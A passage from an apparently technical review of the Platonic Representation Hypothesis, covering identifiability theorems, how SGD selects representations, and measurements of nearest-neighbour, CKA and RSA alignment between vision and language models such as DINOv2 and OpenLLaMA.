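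When ρ is 3, both models assign "cat" a probability of 91%. When ρ is 10, they assign it 99.99%, which leaves so little probability for the other labels that the models can barely differ on them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, falls from 0.13 to 0.0005. The two models' representations don't change, and no linear map relates them. In Model 1 the vector for "truck" is the negative of the vector for "cat". A linear map would have to preserve that relation, but in Model 2 the negative of the "cat" vector is the vector for "dog".

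The theorem's proof fails here because it uses the logarithms of probability ratios. At ρ = 10, Model 1 gives a cat picture a 22,000 times higher probability of showing a dog than a truck, and the reverse is true in Model 2. Both probabilities are below 0.005% in each model, so the disagreement barely affects the loss.

Nielsen and colleagues proved the general result in 2025 with a construction of this kind. They start with a model whose embeddings form one cluster per label, permute the clusters and their unembeddings to get a second model, and then lengthen the unembeddings. As the length grows, the divergence between the two models tends to zero, while their representations stay fixed and linearly unrelated. In a simulation, raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 for linearly equivalent representations,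 never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters in one network, and between the car and horse clusters in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

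This pair of networks is weaker evidence than the construction. The divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't nearly the same, even though they performed equally well. Their representations were also confined to a plane, which limits how ten clusters can be arranged and which classes can lie next to each other. A network with hundreds of dimensions wouldn't have this constraint. The experiment still shows that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because its supporters often use performance to measure how far models have converged.

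### A stricter measure of closeness

For models with common outputs, we can repair the failure by measuring closeness differently. The log-likelihood variance distance, which Nielsen and colleagues introduced in the same paper, compares logarithms of probabilities, so unlikely labels count fully. For each label, it measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled log probabilities varies across inputs. It also measures how much this difference varies across labels for each input, and takes the largest value. In their simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell toward zero.

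If the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2Mε, where M is the dimension of the representations. The guarantee is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). This limit is 0.25 for two dimensions, and the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. For two language models with OpenLLaMA's 3,200 dimensions, the limit would be 0.00016. Nielsen and colleagues say the bound is not tight, so models well above the limit may still be similar, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

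In their 2026 follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues used a simpler quantity, the logit distance. This is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' score vectors, after each model's scores for an input have been centred on zero. If the distance is d, the mean canonical correlation is at least

1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's scores in the least variable of their M directions. Scores that hardly vary in some direction make the bound weak, for the same reason that near-dependent unembeddings weakened the original theorem.

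They also showed that if both models give every output a probability of at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. OpenLLaMA has 32,000 tokens, so τ is at most 1/32,000 and the multiplier is at least about 14 million. It is that small only if the model gives every token the same probability, and it would be far larger for a useful language model. A proof that starts from a small training loss therefore establishes practically nothing about representations unless it adds some assumption about training.

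Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical difference on knowledge distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified pictures of birds, and its ten-dimensional representation also encoded attributes such as the colour of the crest. Students that minimised the KL divergence identified the species slightly more accurately than the teacher (93% against 91%). But a linear readout from their representations recovered the attributes only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and about 3% for guessing. Students trained on a version of the logit distance recovered them 75% of the time, and their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.99, compared with 0.42 for the students trained on KL divergence.

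The KL-trained students were not fully optimised, since the students trained on scores also reached a lower KL divergence. Part of the gap may come from this worse training rather than from the choice of target. Still, the KL-trained students matched the teacher's accuracy but not its representation, even though they shared its architecture, data and labels, none of which DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA have in common.

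### Equivalent models can have different neighbours

Suppose that all these problems had solutions and that DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA were exactly linearly equivalent. The theorem still wouldn't predict their nearest-neighbour score, because an invertible linear map can change which vectors are close, as it did for models A and C. It can even replace a vector's whole list of neighbours. Take three vectors:

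u = (1, 1), v = (1, 0.2), w = (0.1, 1).

The cosine between u and v is 0.83 and that between u and w is 0.77, so v is the nearest neighbour of u. Tripling the second coordinate of all three vectors lowers the cosine between u and v to 0.76 and raises that between u and w to 0.96, so w becomes the nearest neighbour. With k = 1, the neighbour lists of u before and after the change do not overlap.

Two models can also agree on nearest neighbours without being linearly equivalent. Suppose each vector in the four-class example is replaced with a tight cluster of 50 images, and the second model places the clusters differently but keeps the arrangement within each one. With k = 10, every image has the same ten neighbours in both models, all from its own cluster. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is then 1, even though no linear map relates the models. Evidence for linear equivalence is therefore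 not automatically evidence for agreement between neighbours, or vice versa.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) suggest that any similarity that a small KL divergence guarantees is probably not linear. They connect this with Huh and colleagues' finding that representations agree more when compared by nearest neighbours than by standard linear measures. The permuted clusters show why this is plausible. A classifier with a low loss has to keep images of the same class together, but it has much more freedom in how it arranges the classes.

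Papers disagree about whether the trend with scale also depends on the choice of measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists as a puzzle that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that, with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, a calibrated form of CKA also keeps the direction of its trend as language models grow, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question. It proposes describing what two models share by listing the alignment criteria they satisfy. This fits the two examples above better than any single score, because each pair passes one test and fails the other.

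### What follows for convergence

The theorems do not entail that vision and language models converge, and improving OpenLLaMA's predictions wouldn't change that. Just before the unembeddings, the network multiplies each coordinate of its final vector by a learned number. If we change one of these numbers and adjust the unembeddings to cancel the change, as in model C, every prediction stays the same. But the neighbours in the last layer can change, which can change the model's score against DINOv2. The score would tend to rise if we stretched coordinates that reflect distinctions also present in DINOv2's representations, and to fall if we stretched those that reflect grammar or style. Two language models with perfect and identical predictions could therefore have different scores against the same image model.

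The theorems also don't rule out convergence. They give sufficient conditions for equivalence, and models that violate those conditions can become similar for other reasons. The argument about two captions rules out an exact match across everything people might write about a photograph, and Balestriero and LeCun's lower bound rules one out for encoders that retain features of only one modality. Both results are compatible with a close match on particular pairs of images and captions, and with the partial overlap that Koepke and colleagues measured.

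Explaining that overlap therefore requires explaining why training favours some of the many representations that would serve its objective equally well. One result in Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 paper suggests that it does favour some. They trained small networks, with widths from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane, using 20 random starts for each width and discarding networks with an accuracy of 90% or less. Wider networks ended up closer to each other in the log-likelihood variance distance, and their representations were more alike. Every network had the same task and a two-dimensional representation, so the trend may not carry over to larger models or across modalities. But it goes beyond what the theorems predict for networks that fall short of the optimum. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that larger models' inductive biases, their built-in tendencies to learn some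 solutions rather than others, may promote similarity.

They also acknowledge that they studied only the simplest case, different instances of the same model class. They leave it to future work to explain why, in practice, representations often also seem robust to changes in the dataset, architecture and loss.

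## Explanations that rely on how models are trained

When many representations minimise a loss equally well, which one training finds depends on something else, such as the optimiser, the starting weights or the architecture. To explain agreement between vision and language models this way, we would have to show that training favours one kind of optimum, and that the optima it favours for images match those it favours for text.

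### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why larger models trained on more data should converge. According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, each training example and objective adds a constraint, so fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. They count next-token prediction as a diverse set of tasks in itself.

The premise is plausible, but the solutions in a smaller set need not be similar. The inequality 0 < x < 1 has infinitely many solutions and the equation x² = 100 has only two, but those two are much further apart. The same can happen with representations. Suppose that each task computes its answer from f(x) with a linear formula, w·f(x). We can then stretch f(x), as in model C, and adjust every w to cancel the change, however many tasks there are. Extra tasks rule out representations that have lost necessary information,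 but not stretched copies of the ones that remain. Linear identifiability is the exact version of this idea. Once the outputs are varied enough, adding more doesn't reduce the set of possible representations further.

The capacity hypothesis is a shared-optimum argument, since it supposes that there is "a globally optimal representation for standard learning objectives". Two small networks may both fail to reach it and learn different approximations, while two large networks can both reach it. Scale is a reason to believe premise 2, that both models reach the optimum, but premises 1 and 3 remain assumptions. If there are many optima, extra capacity could reduce agreement, because a larger network can represent more of them.

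Only the simplicity bias hypothesis is about which representation a model learns when several fit the training data. Huh and colleagues concede that two models can compute the same mapping on that data with different internal representations, and ask what would stop a billion-parameter model from learning a needlessly complicated one. They answer that deep networks favour simple fits, and that larger networks do so more strongly. This preference can come from an explicit penalty, such as weight decay's penalty on large weights, or from training itself.

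A preference for simplicity could apply to functions or to weights. Models A and C compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions wouldn't favor either one. A preference for simple weights might, but it would lead to agreement only if the simplest weights for an image task and for a text task also produced the same kernel.

### One function, many representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out which preferences determine the kernel in a two-layer linear network. The network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation is h = W₁x. Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output, so W₁ can stretch the hidden vectors in any way that W₂ reverses.

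Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the weights that minimise the squared error on a training set. Many of these solutions have almost arbitrary hidden representations. For a task in which the network had to learn the positions of items in a hierarchy, they found a global optimum at which the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant. The kernel at that optimum reflected the elephant shape, with no trace of the hierarchy.

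They then asked whether additional preferences among these optima would fix the kernel. In the table, X is the matrix of all training inputs.

| Preference | What it minimises | Does it fix the kernel? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good performance on a second dataset | Error on that dataset | No |
| Robustness to noise in the inputs | The size of W₂W₁ | No |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | The sizes of W₁X and W₂ | Yes |
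| Small weights | The sizes of W₁ and W₂ | Yes |

The first two preferences fail because they concern only the function the network computes. But when there is noise in the weights, W₂ amplifies any error in the hidden vectors, and large hidden vectors amplify any error in W₂, so a robust network has to keep both small. A bias towards simplicity can therefore produce agreement in these networks if it applies to the weights or the representation, but not if it applies only to the function.

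Among networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest weights generally have a different kernel from those most robust to weight noise. The two kernels coincide if the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

A nonlinear network's representation can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden vectors of 1,024 images together resembled two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. They searched for this solution deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find one like it. The original network, trained from small random weights, had a representation that reflected the digit classes. Rescaling or duplicating the neurons of such networks,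 or adding unused ones, left the function unchanged but made it more sensitive to noise in the weights.

Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure for this kind of robustness may explain why artificial and biological networks often have similar representations. They describe it as an inductive bias rather than a general principle, and their analysis doesn't cover how training would reach the robust solutions.

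### A proof for deep linear networks

Ziyin and Chuang (2025) argue in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that ordinary training favors some solutions strongly enough to align two networks completely. They explain in detail a result that first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025). The result concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly estimates the gradient of the loss from one or a few training examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

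Their model is the embedded deep linear network,

f(x) = M_O W_D ⋯ W₁ M_I x.

Training adjusts the D matrices W₁ to W_D. M_I and M_O are fixed invertible matrices that stand for the parts of a larger network before and after the trained part.

Networks A and B are trained on the same underlying examples x, but A receives Z_A x and B receives Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible matrices that stand for two modalities. The networks may also differ in depth, width, initial weights and fixed matrices. Both are trained on the same labels y = V\*x + ε, where V\* is the true linear relation and ε is random noise independent of x. By the theorem, at the optima SGD is biased toward, every hidden layer of A has the same kernel as every hidden layer of B, up to a constant factor.

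**Most optima are not aligned.** A network minimises the expected loss whenever its matrices, together with Z, multiply to V\*. One layer can therefore stretch its output in any way the next layer can undo, and almost all of these stretches change the hidden kernel.

**SGD favours optima with small gradients.** SGD takes steps of finite size, so it doesn't follow the slope of the loss exactly. Ziyin and colleagues show that, to first order in the learning rate η, it behaves like continuous descent on the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the gradient. When labels are noisy, the gradients for individual examples average to zero at a global optimum but aren't all zero themselves. Among equally good optima, SGD therefore drifts towards those where these gradients are smallest. Without label noise, the gradients would all be zero at every one of these optima, so the extra term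 wouldn't favour any of them.

**Small gradients require a balance.** Let P be the product of all matrices before a given hidden layer, including Z, so that h = Px. Let Q be the product of all matrices after it. Optimality requires QP = V\*. Stretching h makes the gradients of the next layer larger and those of the previous layer smaller, and their combined size has a minimum where

P Σₓ Pᵀ ∝ Qᵀ Σ_ε Q.

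Here Σₓ is the average of xxᵀ and Σ_ε is the covariance of the label noise. The left side describes how the hidden vectors vary, and the right side describes how the error signals reaching the hidden layer vary.

**The balance determines the kernel.** Together, the two equations determine P up to a rotation and a constant factor. They contain only V\*, Σₓ and Σ_ε, which are the same for both networks. The fixed matrices, the modality matrices and the position of the layer no longer appear, so every hidden layer in both networks has the same kernel up to scale.

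A two-dimensional example shows the selection at work. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, and let the labels be the same two numbers plus equally strong noise. The hidden layer stores (ax₁, bx₂), and the next layer divides by a and b. The expected loss is the same for all nonzero a and b, but the squared gradient is proportional to

a² + 1/a² + b² + 1/b².

This is 4 when a and b are both 1. It rises to 11.1 when b is 3, the stretch that turns model A into model C, so SGD tends toward the unstretched version. If a second network receives x₂ multiplied by ten, its gradients are smallest when a and b are both about 2.7. This representation is larger than the first network's but has the same shape, so their CKA is 1.

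Ziyin and Chuang say that this mechanism differs from Huh and colleagues' three, because all the optima compute the same function and so are equally simple as functions. But it still favours simple representations. In a two-layer network with equally strong noise on every output, the gradient term is a weighted sum of the squared sizes of W₁X and W₂, the same two quantities that robustness to weight noise keeps small. In this case, SGD and robustness select the same kernel up to scale.

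### From the linear model to a transformer

The proof requires the two networks to have the same targets, though their inputs can differ. Suppose that the second network in the example has to predict three times the second label, noise included. SGD is then biased toward a hidden representation with the second coordinate tripled, exactly as in model C. Ziyin and Chuang call this sensitivity to labels surprising and say that nobody has confirmed it empirically. The sensitivity is a serious obstacle to applying the theorem to DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, whose targets are prototypes and tokens respectively and aren't related by anything as simple as an invertible matrix.

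Weight decay also breaks the alignment. If we minimise the size of the weights when the second network receives 10x₂, its second hidden coordinate becomes about 3.2 times as large as its first, and its CKA with the first network falls to 0.77. This happens because the size of the weights needed depends on the scale of the inputs. Ziyin and colleagues show that with both SGD noise and weight decay, training reaches a compromise between balanced gradients and balanced weights.

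Alignment can fail for several other reasons. One dataset may contain features that the other lacks, or the prediction errors may depend on the input. Training may stop at a saddle point, or the aligned optimum may be too sharp for the learning rate. If the training steps are infinitely small, the gradient term disappears and the final representation depends on the initial weights.

Even without these complications, the linear model is very different from a transformer trained on real data. A photograph isn't an invertible linear function of its caption. Transformers compute nonlinear functions, and in an attention layer the input determines how the network combines information from different tokens. In the linear model, the intermediate layers become rotations. Ziyin and Chuang observe that these layers do little meaningful computation, which explains why they all align with one another.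 Researchers usually train transformers with variants of Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, so the gradient term would take a different form.

Some of the theory carries over to nonlinear networks. An attention layer uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so the same kind of balance equation applies to them. Ziyin and colleagues also found a sign of the gradient preference in ResNet18, an image classifier. When they lowered its learning rate during training, its gradients grew, as expected if the higher rate had been keeping them small. This is evidence that the preference exists in nonlinear networks, but not that it aligns their representations.

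### Agreement between untrained networks

Shared architecture is a rival explanation, because it can make networks similar even before training. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers' preferences and the available hardware lead developers to similar designs.

The evidence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding*, in which randomly initialised language models had a higher mean CKA with each other than trained ones did (0.864 against 0.612). The paper compared 14 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, using the representation of each problem's last token. Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 5) was also higher for the random models, at 0.592 against 0.435. The paper concludes that learning makes models' representations less similar.

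The comparison shows that a high score between two language models is not, by itself, evidence of learning. One plausible reason is that all the models receive the same text. A random transformer assigns each token a random vector and mixes these vectors, so two problems that share many tokens may end up close together in any such network. The problems also come from four benchmarks with different formats, so they could form coarse clusters that even an untrained network preserves.

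The score of 0.864 between untrained models doesn't show how much of the agreement between trained models comes from architecture. Subtracting it from the trained models' score of 0.612 would give negative learned agreement, which makes no sense. Two models might group problems by format before training, then group them by subject after training but disagree about where some belong. The score would then fall even though everything the trained models share is learned. A better control would compare each trained model with an untrained version of the other. If those scores were as high as the scores between trained models, architecture and shared inputs would be enough to explain the agreement.

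The result may also depend on the layer. The paper doesn't specify which layers the 0.612 figure covers, and elsewhere it reports a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the random score. Network size also complicates the result, because Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that greater width or depth can inflate similarity scores.

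Architecture alone is a poor explanation for the agreement between image and text representations. An untrained image network and an untrained language model share no input, and nothing in their random weights connects a photograph of a dog with the word "dog". Consistent with this, Balestriero and LeCun found that agreement across modalities was at chance before training. Architecture could still influence which optimum each network learns, but comparing untrained networks doesn't test that.

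### Telling selection from identifiability

The two kinds of explanation differ in how changing the optimiser or the initial weights should affect the kernel. If the loss identifies the kernel, as in the JEPA theorem by Balestriero and LeCun, the kernel should stay the same as long as training still reaches the minimum. If training instead selects among kernels that achieve the same loss, the kernel can change while the loss does not.

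*From Plato to Aristotle* describes an experiment of this kind with linear autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their inputs from an internal representation. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any training-set size met the paper's thresholds for agreement on neighbours or CKA, and neither did any of 500 pairs with unlimited data. With weight decay, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples. Using small initial weights or forcing the two layers to share weights had the same effect. As selection predicts, changing the training procedure produced agreement in these networks when adding data alone did not.

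Weight decay thus aligns linear autoencoders that receive the same kind of input, but it breaks the alignment between Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks when their inputs differ by an invertible matrix. A training procedure that aligns two image models may therefore fail to align an image model with a language model.

The results for nonlinear image networks were less clear. *From Plato to Aristotle* predicted in advance that agreement on neighbours would be unreliable without weight decay, but all 96 pairs of runs trained on 250,000 images agreed. Weight decay did remove the excess disagreement about distances. The optimum that training selects may therefore affect distances more than neighbours.

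Another test, which requires no retraining, is to try changing a trained model's kernel without changing its outputs. If this is possible, the model's objective doesn't identify that kernel. Two examples are Braun and colleagues' elephant in the linear network and the stretching of OpenLLaMA's last layer described earlier. Identifiability might still narrow the possible representations to linear transformations of one another, and selection might then determine which one a model learns.

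For vision and language, a direct test would be to train several image models to one loss and several language models to another, using different optimisers, initial weights and amounts of weight decay within each group. If the similarity scores between image and language models varied widely, the training procedure would be part of the explanation. If they hardly varied, the cause would more likely be something all the runs shared, such as the data, objectives or architectures.

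## Measured alignment between pretrained vision and language models

Theory leaves open how much DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA should agree, but measurements can help because three accounts of the agreement predict different scores. If the models had reached an exact shared optimum that fixes the kernel, they would have the same neighbours for every item and score 1. If Huh and colleagues' conjectured cap holds, scores should rise as models improve, then level off once the models share everything that images and captions both convey. If the models agree only on categories, both will put dogs near dogs, but how close two dogs are in one model will be unrelated to how close they are in the other.

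To calculate the last prediction, suppose two models sort 1,024 image–caption pairs into the same 16 categories of 64 and order the items within each category at random. Each model then draws an item's ten neighbours from the same 63 candidates. On average, the two lists share 10/63 of their items, which gives a score of 0.16.

### The 2024 measurements

The highest score that Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model was also 0.16, compared with a chance level of about 0.01. They used 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, and set k to 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained to classify images, reconstruct hidden parts of them, match crops of the same image (DINOv2) or match images with captions (CLIP). Alignment with the vision models rose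 roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted four million tokens of web text.

CLIP agreed with the language models more than the other vision models did, and fine-tuning it to classify images reduced the agreement. Because CLIP learned from captions, its score is not evidence about vision and language models trained separately. It is still a useful reference point for the other models' scores, since even CLIP scored far below the maximum of 1.

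Each score comes from the best-matching pair of layers, because no theory predicted which layers should agree. For the vision model, Huh and colleagues used the vector at the class token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image. For the language model, they averaged the vectors of all the caption's tokens. The last token's vector, the one linear identifiability concerns, did not align strongly on its own.

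Keeping the best of several hundred scores inflates the result even for unrelated models, but only slightly here. If the overlaps of different items were independent, chance scores would vary by about 0.001 around 0.01, and the best of 300 would be about 0.013.

The upward trend is harder to interpret than the gap between 0.16 and 1 because it is consistent with all three accounts. Better language models could be approaching a shared optimum, extracting more of what captions convey, or simply sorting captions into categories more reliably. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong alignment, with noise accounting for the gap, or poor alignment, with major differences still to explain.

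### Larger galleries

The three accounts diverge more clearly when neighbours are drawn from a larger set. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 WIT pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger sets, called galleries. The largest contained 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. In a small gallery, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be another vehicle. In a gallery of millions, the closest match for DINOv2 may be a car in the same pose, while the closest for OpenLLaMA may be a caption about the same model of car. Both are good matches, but they come from different pairs.

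The table compares the scores for DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B with the scores expected from the 16 imaginary categories. If the two models had exactly the same kernel, the score in every row would be 1.

| Gallery | k | Measured score | 16 shared categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 pairs | 10 | 0.135 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 pairs | 1 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| 15 million pairs | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00001 |
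| 15 million pairs | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Koepke and colleagues found the same decline when they chose the best layers separately for each gallery size, up to a million pairs. It also appeared with larger versions of both models, with CLIP in place of DINOv2, and with the language models Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B in place of OpenLLaMA. Agreement with a language model also fell for video and audio encoders as their galleries grew to 100,000 items.

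A decline alone is not evidence against a shared optimum, because even two nearly identical kernels disagree more in a dense gallery, where a small error can swap two neighbours that are almost equally close. Koepke and colleagues therefore tested pairs of models from the same modality. OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of items at every gallery size, and the base and giant versions of DINOv2 did for 35% to 45%. DINOv2 and CLIP, which have different training recipes, agreed less than these pairs. Still, no score within a modality fell by more than half, while the cross-modal score at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold. If DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA are approximating a shared optimum, their errors must be much larger than those between two vision models.

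The cross-modal score stays roughly level if k grows with the gallery so that each list always contains the nearest 1% of items. This stability is almost automatic, because for two fixed models a larger gallery gives a better estimate of the same quantity, the overlap between their nearest 1% of all possible items. Koepke and colleagues interpret the stability as agreement on broad categories, but the score would be equally stable, at 1, if the models shared an exact optimum. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the decline at fixed k at least partly to a change of scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger gallery cover shorter distances and the score therefore tests finer agreement.

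### How far above chance the remaining agreement is

A score of 0.008 is small, but it is far above chance for a gallery of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues' formula, k divided by the gallery size, gives a chance level of about 0.0000007, so the score is roughly 12,000 times chance. They report about 800 times chance, which fits a gallery of one million.

They answer this objection by arguing that identical representations would agree on neighbours at every level of detail, so an overlap of about 1% indicates partial, coarse agreement however far it exceeds chance. This is a good argument against convergence to one representation, but a weaker argument that the agreement is only coarse. Two models that shared only 16 categories would score about 16 times chance in any large gallery, whereas the measured ratio rises from 14 to 12,000 as the gallery grows. The real models also chose the same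 nearest neighbour in the small gallery more than three times as often as the categories predict.

Near-duplicates may account for part of this excess, since almost any two models would place them close together. Koepke and colleagues inspected examples from the larger galleries and found that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels.

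A replication in *From Plato to Aristotle* also suggests that vision and language models agree on finer distinctions than broad categories. It used COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions, and 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model. As the gallery grew 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384 images, the median score at k = 10 fell about 11-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. It would have fallen 64-fold if the models agreed only by chance or only on a few large categories. Over the same range, the score fell about 2.4-fold for pairs of vision models and hardly at all for pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed. Nested categories would fit the vision-language results better than a fixed set of categories, with the models agreeing on animals, somewhat less on dogs, and less still on kinds of dog.

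### Agreement within a category

ImageNet, a dataset whose photographs have class labels, allows a more direct test. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for the ImageNet validation images. They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each of two models and correlates the rankings.

If the models agreed only on which class each image belongs to, their correlation within a single class would be zero. The measured within-class correlation between DINOv2 and the language models was 77% to 85% of that between pairs of vision models. This is surprisingly high, given the paper's conclusion that the modalities share only coarse structure. Over the whole dataset, the corresponding figure was 51% to 58%. The two ranges use different baselines, because the correlation between vision models was itself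 measured separately in each case, so they don't show that the models agree better within classes than between them. But the within-class result does rule out the simplest form of category agreement, at least when the captions are this detailed.

Koepke and colleagues then asked which parts of the representations agree. When they kept only the three directions in which each representation varies most, the RSA between DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75. Adding all the other directions lowered it to 0.55. The same step lowered RSA by only 0.02 for a pair of vision models and 0.003 for a pair of language models. Since models of the same modality agree about the added directions, those directions contain more than noise. CKA between DINOv2-base and OpenLLaMA-3B fell by only 0.01, because the three main directions make up 80% of its weight for this pair. Two models can therefore have a high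 CKA and still disagree extensively about finer structure.

If the information cap were the only obstacle, long captions should bring agreement between the modalities close to the level found within a single modality. Longer captions did help, but only up to a point. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model represent fine structure consistently but organise it differently. That seems reasonable, though even 500 words leave out much of a photograph, and what the captions included depended on a single captioning model.

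### Several captions for one image

All of these comparisons match each image with one caption, but in the WIT dataset about a quarter of images have more than one caption and 7% of captions belong to more than one image. To test the effect of multiple matches, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph. Adding the extra images lowered the score at k = 10 from 0.119 to 0.012, and adding the extra captions lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008.

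This decline comes from how the score counts neighbours. When a caption has 12 images, each image's nearest neighbours are mostly the other 11 images of that caption, while the caption's neighbours must be captions of other images. The two neighbour lists then differ even if the models agree perfectly about which captions are alike. CKA and RSA hardly changed on the same data, so Koepke and colleagues treat the decline as a limitation of the nearest-neighbour score.

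The score would fall under either a cap or category agreement, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. It does show that the published scores depend on one-to-one pairing. Either way, an exact shared kernel is impossible here, as it was when one word covered two events.

### Stronger language models

Koepke and colleagues tested whether alignment keeps growing as models improve. They fitted a straight line to the 19 language models in the original study, using benchmark performance to predict alignment with DINOv2, and then checked how well the line predicted the alignment of 36 newer models.

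They scored the line's predictions with R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than guessing the newer models' average, and negative if they are worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original models | R², newer models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText | Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
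| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues for the two benchmarks closest to next-token prediction but not for the other four, where models that outperform the best of the original set don't align better with DINOv2. Newer models without fine-tuning for chat or reasoning also depart from the trend, so that fine-tuning isn't the cause. The trend doesn't hold on any of the six benchmarks when alignment is measured with CKA or RSA instead of the nearest-neighbour score.

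The breakdown is less severe than the negative R² values make it look. Scores on GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2 predicted alignment only moderately well among the original models, so there was less of a trend to continue. R² also becomes strongly negative when the newer models' alignment scores lie close together, because their average is then a hard prediction to beat.

Both the information cap and category agreement predict that alignment will level off. A language model that already extracts what a short caption conveys, or already recognises its category, gains no alignment from being better at arithmetic. Convergence towards a shared optimum predicts continued growth, but the experiment can't rule out such convergence because it held the vision side fixed. Alignment levelled off with all four versions of DINOv2 used, but it might not with future vision models. Herbst and colleagues recovered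 the trend with cleaner captions, which favours the information cap over category agreement because it suggests that the original captions were limiting the score.

The tendency of better language models to align more closely with DINOv2 also depends on the size of the gallery. With a million WIT pairs and k = 10, the trend disappeared even for models that show it on 1,024 pairs. It returned when k was 1% of the gallery. So better language models do match DINOv2 more closely on broad neighbourhoods, but the measurements show no such improvement for close neighbours.

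### Separating agreement from chance

Larger models could also seem to agree more for a statistical reason. Two independent representations still have a CKA above zero on a finite sample, because some directions match by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. It can be substantial when a model has several thousand dimensions and the dataset has 1,024 pairs. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because the best score is chosen from more layer pairs. The nearest-neighbour score is less affected, because its chance level for one pair of layers is k/(n − 1), whatever the width of the models.

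Their remedy, null calibration, estimates the chance level by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. In their experiments, they computed the score for 200 shuffles and took as a threshold τ the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect score remains 1. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the same shuffle applies to every layer and each shuffle gets its own maximum, so that the threshold includes the advantage of choosing the best pair.

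Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original WIT data. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

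At face value, this result counts against an exact shared optimum, which would make distances agree as well. It does not distinguish between the other two accounts. Shuffling breaks every connection between images and captions, including their shared categories, so any score above the threshold could come from categories alone.

### Calibration and the choice of layer

*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the claim about CKA, arguing that the layer with the highest chance level need not be the one with the most real agreement. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary appreciably. If one layer has a very high effective dimension, it sets the threshold for the whole model, and calibration subtracts too much from the score of the layer with the most real agreement.

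In the following invented example, each language model has two layers, and for simplicity the threshold equals the chance level.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1: CKA (chance level) | 0.45 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.10) |
| Layer 2: CKA (chance level) | 0.22 (0.20) | 0.42 (0.40) |
| Calibrated maximum over layers | 0.31 | 0.17 |
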